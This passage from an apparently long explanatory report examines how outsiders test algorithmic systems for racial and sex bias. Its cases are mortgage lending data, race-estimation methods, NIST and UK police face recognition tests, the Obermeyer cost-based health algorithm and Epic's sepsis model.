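Four trade groups replied that the analysis lacked credit scores and credit histories. The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA) said regulators had been clear that denial gaps in HMDA data alone cannot be used to assess fair lending. Two of the named lenders said their own analyses did not show such gaps, but outsiders could not check those analyses. The MBA and other trade groups had earlier objected to the government collecting credit scores and the two ratios, according to The Markup's story as republished by News 12. The complaint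 about missing data is awkward given that history, but its statistical point is correct.

### What the credit score changes

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, all economists in the Federal Reserve System, used the confidential file, which includes the scores, for *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024). They studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, including refinancing and government-backed loans.

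All these applications had gone through automated underwriting, in which software recommends whether to approve a loan. The main systems come from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages. The software is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, and the lender can overrule its recommendation.

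| | Martinez | Bhutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public, 2019 | Confidential, 2018–2019 |
| Loans | Conventional home purchase | Conventional and government-backed; purchase and refinancing |
| Applications | 2.4 million | About 9 million |
| Credit score and software recommendation | No | Yes |
| Black–white gap after adjustment | Odds ratio of 1.8 | 2.0 percentage points |
| Latino–white gap | Odds ratio of 1.4 | 0.9 points |
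| Asian–white gap | Odds ratio of 1.5 (includes Pacific Islanders) | 1.4 points |

Before any adjustment, the Black–white gap in denial rates was 9.1 percentage points. The software's recommendations alone would have produced a gap of 8.5 points. Comparing only applicants with the same recommendation reduced the lenders' gap to 4.3 points, and also adjusting for credit score, the two ratios, income, lender and other factors reduced it to 2.0.

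Bhutta and colleagues also added the factors in stages, using a slightly larger sample that included applications without a software recommendation.

| Factors held constant | Black–white gap, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Income, loan amount, county and month, co-applicant | 8.4 |
| The same, plus credit score | 5.0 |
| The same, plus both ratios | 3.2 |
| The same, plus the particular lender | 2.7 |

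The credit score removes 3.4 points here, but that isn't quite the effect it would have for an outsider such as The Markup, which already had the two ratios. The ratios overlap with the score because people with heavy debts tend to have lower scores. The table has no row with the ratios but without the score, so it does not show how much the withheld score would add to the public data.

The studies seem to disagree partly because they use different units. For conventional home purchase loans, the ones most like The Markup's, Bhutta and colleagues found a Black–white gap of 1.5 percentage points. If lenders deny 5% of white applicants, that gap is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.3, compared with The Markup's 1.8. On the same assumption, The Markup's odds ratio is equivalent to a gap of about 3.7 points. That is still more than twice as large, but the two estimates are closer than "nearly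 twice as likely" and "2 points" suggest.

The studies also account for lenders differently. Bhutta and colleagues compare people who applied to the same lender, while Martinez adjusts only for the lender's type and size. If Black applicants more often go to lenders that turn down many people of every race, the gap widens in Martinez's analysis but not in theirs. Their approach is better for judging whether a lender treats its own applicants alike, but it leaves out the disadvantage of applying more often to lenders with high denial rates.

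Another estimate using the newer risk data was close to theirs. An economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, found remaining gaps of 2 to 3 points for Black and Hispanic applicants, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* (2022).

### The points that remain

Bhutta and colleagues argue that even 2 points overstates discrimination by lenders, because lenders see information that the confidential file leaves out, such as an applicant's cash reserves. The underwriting software also receives some of this information, but it can't use race. Yet among applicants who looked identical in the file, it recommended denying Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white ones. The two groups must therefore have differed, on average, in something the file does not record.

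This argument is weaker for other groups. The software's unexplained gap was zero for Hispanic applicants and 0.2 points for Asian applicants, so it can't account for most of the lenders' gaps of 0.9 and 1.4 points.

The economists also compared the 100 largest lenders. Lenders that were stricter with white applicants tended to have larger gaps for minority applicants, with a correlation of 0.63 for Black applicants. The Black–white gap was 0.7 points in the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points in the strictest third. The economists infer that strict lenders apply tougher standards on unrecorded factors and that fewer minority applicants meet those standards.

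But bias could produce the same pattern. Suppose every lender denies Black applicants 1.3 times as often as similar white applicants. A lender that denies 5% of white applicants has a gap of 1.5 percentage points, while one that denies 15% has a gap of 4.5 points.

The reasons lenders gave for denials are also ambiguous. Much of the unexplained gap came from applications they marked as incomplete or impossible to verify, but an incomplete file can result from unequal treatment if staff give some applicants less help. In a separate survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays.

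The study gives strong evidence that recorded risk factors account for most of the gap, but weaker evidence that the rest is not discrimination. At least ten of the 100 lenders had unexplained gaps of 4 points or more, and the paper does not name them. No public analysis both names lenders and adjusts for credit scores. The Markup could name lenders but could not adjust for scores, and the Federal Reserve economists, who could adjust for them, named no lenders.

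As a compromise, the CFPB could publish credit scores in bands, as it already does with high and low debt-to-income ratios. Bhutta and colleagues grouped most scores into 10-point bands. Wider bands would protect privacy better and would probably still allow much of the adjustment.

### What a credit score carries

Adjusting for credit scores shows whether a lender treats people with the same score alike, but not whether the score itself is fair. The average score in the Federal Reserve study was 685 for Black applicants and 726 for white applicants. National Mortgage News' *Report finds racial bias in mortgage AI decisioning, MBA fires back* points out that traditional scores can put people of color at a disadvantage because these borrowers have had less access to banks and to assets that build credit. For example, someone who has paid rent on time for ten years may have a lower score than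 someone who has paid off a credit card over the same period.

The Markup's entry for the Online Journalism Awards adds that the scoring model then used in mortgage lending was built on data from the 1990s. The entry is partly wrong to complain that nobody outside Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac knows exactly which factors their software uses, because Fannie Mae publishes a list of the factors, though not the algorithm. Rent history was not on the list during the period Bhutta and colleagues studied, but Fannie Mae has since added it.

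A score can predict default accurately and still reflect past discrimination. If someone loses a job because of an employer's bias and then misses loan payments, their higher risk is real, but discrimination helped cause it. Bhutta and colleagues accept this. They set out to measure disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of race. They did not test for disparate impact, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient business justification. Their adjustment removes about 7 of the 9 points, but it does not show that those 7 points are fair.

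### Whether lenders refused the right people

Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) records show the lending decision but not whether the borrower repaid. Adding repayment data would cover only the people who got loans, a problem known as selective labels. Such data can mislead if, for example, a lender approves people in group A with up to a 10% risk of default but people in group B only up to 6%. The repayment data would then include no group B borrowers with risks between 6% and 10%, although the lender approves group A applicants in that range.

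| Risk of default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 approved | 200 approved |
| 6% | 100 approved | 500 approved |
| 10% | 100 approved | 300 refused |

The lender applied a stricter cutoff to group B, refusing 300 people who were no riskier than 100 people it approved in group A. A tester who compares only average default rates might conclude that the lender is too generous to group B, because 4.9% of its approved borrowers default (34 of 700), compared with 3.2% in group A (32 of 1,000). Group B's average is higher only because fewer of its members are in the safest category. To detect the stricter cutoff, the tester has to compare the riskiest people approved in each group rather than the averages.

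Bhutta and colleagues give this as one reason for not using default rates to test for discrimination. Another is that default is a poor measure of a lender's losses, because the government guarantees many of the loans.

Differences between lenders could provide some of the missing outcomes. If a strict lender and a lenient one get similar applicants, the repayment records of the extra people the lenient one approves show how some of the people the strict one refused would have repaid. Bhutta and colleagues had repayment data for 48 lenders and found that fewer borrowers at the stricter ones fell 60 days behind within a year. But they couldn't match these loans to individual applications, so they couldn't compare the results by race. Matching the two files would allow that comparison, though there would still be no repayment data for people whom every lender refuses.

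### Guessing race when lenders may not ask

For most other consumer credit, such as credit cards and car loans, Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking about race. The regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA). This restriction makes it harder for a lender to discriminate deliberately, but it also means the records lack the race data that a fairness test needs.

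Testers therefore often estimate race from surnames and addresses. The usual method starts with census figures on the racial mix of people with each surname, then updates them using where the applicant lives. For race $r$, surname $s$ and neighbourhood $g$, the probability is

$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}$$

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying the odds of 40 to 60 by three gives 120 to 60, so the applicant has a 67% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that, within each race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

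The tester can then give this applicant a weight of 0.67 in the Black group and 0.33 in the white group, or assign the more likely race. Either choice can bias the result. For example, suppose there are two districts with 1,000 applicants each. The northern district is 80% group A and 20% group B, the southern district is 20% group A and 80% group B, and the tester knows only where each applicant lives.

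| How the lender decides | True gap in approvals | Estimate using probabilities | Estimate using the likelier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By group: approves 60% of A and 40% of B | 20 points | 7 points | 12 points |
| By district: approves 60% in the north and 40% in the south | 12 points | 12 points | 20 points |

If the lender discriminates by group, using group probabilities and assigning each applicant to the likelier group both understate the approval gap, because each district's approval rate mixes the two groups. If the lender decides by district, using probabilities gives the correct gap, but assigning the likelier group overstates it. The tester therefore can't tell the direction of the error without already knowing how the lender decides, which the test is meant to find out.

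Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the estimate of their race relies heavily on address. It is likely to misclassify Black people in mostly white areas, who may also have different incomes and credit records from Black people elsewhere. Mortgage data can help measure these errors because they include both race and census tract. But they don't include names, so an outsider can check only the address part of the method.

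### Combining a lender's data with a census

Two papers from the same team at University College London use methods that avoid guessing each person's race. Both assume that the lender has a table with columns such as savings and occupation, and that a census provides another with columns such as occupation and ethnicity. The shared column, here occupation, links the two tables.

*Beyond Internal Data: Constructing Complete Datasets for Fairness Testing* builds a synthetic table containing occupation, savings and ethnicity. The simplest version of the method draws an occupation, then draws savings from the lender's records for that occupation, and ethnicity from census figures for the same occupation. This works if savings and ethnicity are unrelated among people in the same occupation. If teachers of one ethnicity have less savings than teachers of another, the synthetic data erase the difference,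 and a tool that favors people with more savings looks fairer than it is.

The researchers tested the method by splitting three complete public datasets in two, rebuilding them, and comparing the results with the originals. On COMPAS data, one version reproduced the racial gaps to three decimal places. On US income data, the impact ratio for sex was off by as little as 0.002. Results for age in a German credit dataset were worse.

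The best results are less impressive given the columns used to link the datasets. For COMPAS, the linking column was the system's own score for violent reoffending, which is not in any census. For the income data, one version used family relationship, with categories such as "husband" and "wife" that almost reveal a person's sex. A lender linking its files to a census by occupation should expect less accuracy.

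The second paper, *Beyond Internal Data: Bounding and Estimating Fairness from Incomplete Data*, drops the assumption about savings and ethnicity. It searches for every combined table that fits both sources, calculates the gap in each, and reports the highest and lowest gaps. The reasoning is similar to that behind the bounds for missing applicant data in New York's hiring audits.

Suppose 20 of 100 applicants in an occupation belong to group B. If the lender approves 95 of the 100, it must have approved at least 15 of the 20, so group B's approval rate is between 75% and 100%. If it approves 50 of the 100, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The bounds are therefore narrow only when the linking column (here, occupation) strongly predicts either the decision or group membership.

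In 25,000 simulated tests, the range always contained the true value, but it was usually wide, averaging 57 percentage points for the difference in approval rates. The paper also averages all the possible results into a single estimate and calls it reasonably accurate because its errors average almost zero across the simulations. But the errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, so the estimate for any one lender could be far off.

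For one model trained on the income data, even the upper bound on the impact ratio was below 0.8, so the tester could report a failure under the four-fifths rule without seeing anyone's sex alongside their prediction. The experiments used only three columns with two values each, and computing time grows exponentially as more are added. The method also assumes that the census represents the people the system will assess, but loan applicants can differ from the general population, especially if some groups expect refusal and don't apply.

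### The rules in late 2026

The CFPB changed Regulation B twice in 2026. Mortgage reporting comes under a separate regulation, so neither change altered what mortgage lenders must report.

In 2010, Congress told lenders to collect data on loans to small businesses, including the race and sex of each business's main owners. The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) revises which lenders and loans the rule covers, what counts as a small business, and which data lenders collect. The consultancy KPMG describes it as a narrowing of the agency's 2023 rule and quotes the CFPB's reason, that a long-term system should begin with "core lending products, lenders, small businesses and data points". The new rule took effect on 30 June 2026, but lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply.

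The other change concerns disparate impact. *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's web page for Regulation B, says that a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule is effective from 21 July. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have their own strict anti-discrimination rules. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB's rule does not amend.

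The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn parts of the rule, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls the case the second against the rule.

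If the rule survives, statistics will still matter under ECOA as evidence that a lender treats similar applicants differently because of race. But if a gap disappears once a tester adjusts for credit scores, the CFPB will not be able to bring a disparate-impact claim under that law, even if the scores unjustifiably disadvantage one group.

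## Face recognition tests run by government laboratories

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, keeps its own collections of photographs and uses them to test face recognition software that developers send it. In the earlier cases, outside testers depended on data that somebody else held.

Developers from any country can enter NIST's face recognition tests for free. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST scientist, describes them as black-box tests on sequestered data. NIST sees only the software's outputs, and developers never see the photographs. NIST publishes each algorithm's error rates under the developer's name, but it doesn't certify products, and developers don't have to take part.

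NIST's tests also avoid two problems that affect court and lending records. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so the outcome label is not a proxy, and no earlier decision has hidden the outcome for some people.

### How the tests work

Face recognition software compares two photographs and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. The system's owner, not the developer or NIST, chooses the threshold, which sets the balance between false matches and missed matches.

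In one-to-one matching, the software checks a face against a single photograph, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many matching, it searches a gallery of photographs for a face, as when police try to identify someone caught on camera.

For its one-to-one tests, NIST finds the threshold at which each algorithm wrongly matches 0.003% of pairs overall, or about one in 33,000. It applies that threshold to everyone and calculates a separate false match rate for each combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. According to NIST's results page, *FRTE Demographics*, the two people in each pair are of the same sex, age group and region. This makes the test harder than one on random pairs, since few systems confuse people who differ in all three.

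NIST tests missed matches separately from false matches, by comparing airport entry photographs with good portraits. Missed matches depend heavily on the photography, for example whether the camera underexposes dark skin, but false match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent.

A small difference in one-to-one matching can become a large one in a search. If the software compares a face with $N$ others and each comparison has a probability $f$ of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is

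$$1-(1-f)^N$$

Police might search a gallery of $N$ = 1,000 people for someone who is not in it but is of the same sex, age group and region as everyone who is. If the false match rate $f$ is 0.003% per comparison, the chance of a false match is about 3%. For a group with ten times that rate, it is 26%. Some search software doesn't make $N$ separate comparisons, so NIST also tests one-to-many matching directly. In one of Grother's examples, a threshold nominally set to give one false positive in 500 searches gave about one in 16 for East Asian women and one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

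### The 2019 report and the latest results

NIST published its first large study of these differences in December 2019. The study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Only the police mugshots had race labels, so for the other collections NIST used country of birth as a rough proxy and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

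Campaigners and the industry drew opposite conclusions from the report. Privacy SOS, a campaign site, stressed that most algorithms produced between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for white men. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* pointed to six suppliers whose search algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives. The algorithms varied so much that both can be right, and a buyer therefore needs the results for the algorithm it plans to use.

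Error rates in newer software still differ widely between demographic groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the leading one-to-one algorithm as of March 2025 wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65 and about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Before rounding, the rate for the women was 358 times the rate for the men. Across the top ten algorithms, the average rate of wrong matches was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

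The 358-fold gap compares the two most extreme groups, and a ratio of two noisy estimates is noisier than either. But the three averages are broader and more reliable, and multiplying them gives about 307, so a gap of roughly that size is expected.

The Federation also quotes the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, who says the company finds racial differences of about a factor of 1.5 in practice. Outsiders can't check that figure or find out why it differs so much from NIST's.

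### The case for secret photographs

Developers who had the test photographs could raise their scores by tuning their software to those faces, even if it got no better at recognising anyone else. The Federation considers such tuning especially unlikely with NIST's collections because they are private and very large. A developer that submits repeatedly could still learn something from its scores, but far less than from the images. NIST could hardly publish millions of police and immigration photographs in any case.

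Nobody outside NIST can check its photographs as Barenstein checked ProPublica's COMPAS file, so outsiders have to trust the labels. If a visa photograph carries the wrong name, the software may correctly match two pictures of one person, and NIST will count a false match. The Federation warns that such mistakes may be more common in some countries than in others, and that cameras and lighting may differ too. Either could make a group's false match rate look higher than it is. NIST could reduce the need for this trust without publishing anything by letting independent researchers inspect a random sample on its premises.

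### Gender Shades, a small test from outside

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built their own test set instead of using a government collection. They gathered official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to roughly balance the set by skin type and sex. They used the photographs to test three commercial products that guess a person's sex from the face. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

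The set's balance made the gap visible. If darker-skinned women had made up only 5% of the photographs, their 34.7% error rate would have added less than 2 percentage points to the overall rate, and a vendor could still have advertised high accuracy. The set contained only about 270 darker-skinned women, but that was more than enough to detect a gap of over 30 points.

*Gender Shades* tested how well products guessed a person's sex, so it did not measure how often they confused two people. Its set had only one photograph of each politician, and calculating missed matches requires at least two of the same person. The set was also far too small to measure errors that occur once in thousands of comparisons. Because the photographs came from public sources, a developer could collect similar ones and tune its product to them. NIST's tests are better for measuring rare errors, but *Gender Shades*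 needed no cooperation from the developers, and outsiders could inspect its photographs.

### Testing the British police's search tool

British police use software from the company Cognitec to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces search some 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain, about 25,000 times a month. The Home Office buys the software for the police and commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it, so the laboratory was working for the user's side and was not an external tester. The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025.

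The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test using 3,914 photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory put one photograph of each volunteer into a gallery with about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. It searched the gallery with the other 3,513 photographs to see whether the software could find the right person. It then searched with all 3,914, each time removing that volunteer's photograph from the gallery so that any match would be false.

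With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But software without a threshold always returns a candidate, even when the right person is not in the gallery. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The false positive rate here is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that returned at least one match.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
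|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found, when present | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positive rate, everyone | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
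| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. The exact ratio is unreliable because the white women's rate probably comes from a single volunteer, since its standard error is as large as the rate. But the gap is real. Although only 60 Black women took part, the 95% interval for their rate runs from about 5% to 15%.

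At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed more people, and it missed some groups more than others. It found 99% of the Asian men who were in the gallery and 83% of the Black men. Zero false positives among so few volunteers is also weak evidence that the false positive rate is low. If each of the 60 Black women counts as one trial, because photographs of the same person are not independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on their false positive rate.

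The same caution applies to the replacement algorithm the Home Office has bought, which it says the police can use at settings with "no significant demographic variation". The old algorithm's false positive rates also showed no significant variation at the 0.85 setting, because there were too few errors to test. A test with a few hundred volunteers is too small to show that a stricter setting treats everyone equally.

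### Who knew, and when

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men. According to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, the laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office between March and October 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October.

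Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal police documents, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

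The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, but the Home Office did not publish it for another eight months. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said it had learned of the bias only the week before. It called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Two police and crime commissioners said in a statement for the APCC, their national association, that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

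The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office's summary hints at it. According to the summary, the software at the police's threshold finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the false positive rate for Black women is 9.9% or higher.

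The police had a reason to want the lower threshold, but the figures don't show how strong it was. Even at a threshold of 0.90, the software found 92% of the right people in the laboratory. If real searches worked like the laboratory's, the fall from 56% to 14% would mean most of the lost matches were false. But blurred camera images produce lower scores than good portraits, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct matches. To find out, the police would have had to record which matches turned out to be correct.

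The ACLU's test of Amazon's face recognition software led to a similar argument. The software matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots at its default threshold of 80%, and Amazon replied that police should use 99%.

### Photographs and galleries outside the laboratory

The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, but police often have only a frame from a security camera. The Federation gives an example from NIST's tests in which the best algorithm for mugshots missed about 18 times as many matches when it compared kiosk photographs with visa pictures. Even the kiosk photographs are much better than most surveillance images. Poor images can also cause false matches. Grother shows that very low-resolution images of different people can get high similarity scores.

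The custody photographs can also be of poor quality. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that a watchdog raised concerns about the ones Scottish police take and upload to the national database.

The real gallery holds 19 million photographs, about 100 times as many as the test gallery. If every comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, the overall false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 would rise from 2.7% to about 94%. The true rate would be lower because false matches cluster around certain faces, but it would still be well above 2.7%, so a police force can't take its error rate directly from the laboratory's table.

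The mix of people police search for also affects who is at risk from false matches. A false match puts someone in the gallery at risk, not the unknown person in the camera image. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person police are searching for, so a group that police search for more often will supply more false candidates. The laboratory estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that police searches match the ethnic and gender mix of arrests.

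| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top-ranked false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the false candidates is therefore much smaller than expected from their error rate alone, but about nine times their share of arrests. The estimate still uses the laboratory's balanced gallery, which does not resemble the real database.

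### The human check

The Home Office's main defence is that the software never decides anything, because a trained operator looks at the candidates, an investigator checks any match the operator confirms, and police must find other evidence before acting. The laboratory did not test any of these steps.

Checking the software's candidates is hard because they are the most similar faces it found among millions. According to Grother's slides, when the right person was not on a list of eight candidates, people correctly rejected the whole list only 72% of the time and apparently chose someone the other 28%. Software is also far better than most people at comparing strangers' faces, so a reviewer may not notice its mistakes. Other evidence, such as an alibi, is a stronger safeguard than a second look at the photographs.

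At the Home Office's request, the police inspectorate examined how forces use retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of stored images, and reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some had acted on possible matches without enough further checks. Officers had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, and each one adds another person whom the software can wrongly suggest.

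CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells such software, gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. It also says that police did not always log their searches. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of correct matches.

Wilding and Boffey write that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. This is weak evidence that there were none, because forces don't record every search. It also doesn't cover people whom police questioned but did not arrest. The Federation counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to face recognition errors.

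### New oversight in 2026

The ICO audited several forces. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police had paused live face recognition, which scans passers-by, over possible accuracy and bias problems. By August the ICO was urging forces to improve their data governance (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). The replacement algorithm was due for operational testing early in the year, but in November the inspectorate still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

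The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a law on police face recognition and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology three weeks later.

The new body could start by requiring forces to log the threshold and result of every search, then follow up a random sample of a few thousand searches. Some outcomes would still be missing, because investigators usually learn the truth only about the candidates they pursue. But the sample would provide the first estimate of how often the tool points to the wrong person in real investigations, and would help show whether that rate differs by race and sex.

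## Hospital prediction tools and AI medical devices

Hospital software often predicts something that nobody records directly, such as how ill a patient is, whereas NIST can know whether two photographs show the same person. Developers of hospital software therefore have to choose a substitute to use as the outcome label. The best-known fairness study in medicine is about one such choice.

### A tool that predicted cost

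Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so software scores the patients and the hospital considers those with the highest scores. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial tool of this kind at a large academic hospital. The researchers obtained records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, including the scores, the data behind them, and each patient's later costs and health.

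The developer had trained the tool to predict medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same regardless of race, but the Black patients were sicker. At the hospital's cutoff for automatically putting patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

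The gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* attributes the lower spending mainly to unequal access to care. Suppose each condition adds $2,500 to a white patient's yearly costs and $2,000 to a Black patient's. A programme that admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000 will take white patients with four conditions, but Black patients only if they have five.

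The researchers first simulated admissions to the programme, replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained new models on the same records with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 27% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the label therefore raised the Black share substantially, but by less than the simulation suggests.

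*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers limited their conclusions to one algorithm at one medical centre. However, the developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. A new label combining cost with health reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The hospital records are more than ten years old, so they provide little evidence about the tools hospitals use today.

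A tester without separate data on health would have passed this tool. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (September 2026) argues that conventional validity checks would also have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured label.

Later researchers have made the choice of label a standard question. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which tests its questions on hospital readmission models, asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. None is relevant to stroke, but all three appear more in the records of people who see doctors frequently. Counting chronic conditions has a milder form of the same weakness, because undiagnosed conditions are left out.

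### The Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-records software to many US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a large test.

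Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

The Michigan researchers measured the model's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers got 0.63.

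At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before it switches the model on. Tuning could have changed the numbers of missed cases and alerts, because lowering the threshold catches more cases but produces more alerts. Moving the threshold would not have changed the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. A hospital could not easily have retrained the model either, since the first version had "static coefficients", according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different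 Sepsis Definitions*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, which is no better than guessing, to 0.83.

Part of the disagreement with Epic's figures may come from how the company built and tested the model, which used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects sepsis, so a model that reacts to the order can look accurate without identifying cases that doctors had missed.

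### Why it took a hospital

Epic also said that its customers could see the model's formula, inputs and accuracy figures. But an outsider with the formula could only have tried it on invented patients, as La Quadrature du Net did with the French benefits score. To calculate the share of sepsis cases that the model misses, a tester needs the model's score for each patient at each moment, the times of every laboratory result and dose of antibiotics, and a record of who developed sepsis and when. The hospital holds these data, and medical privacy rules restrict who else may have them.

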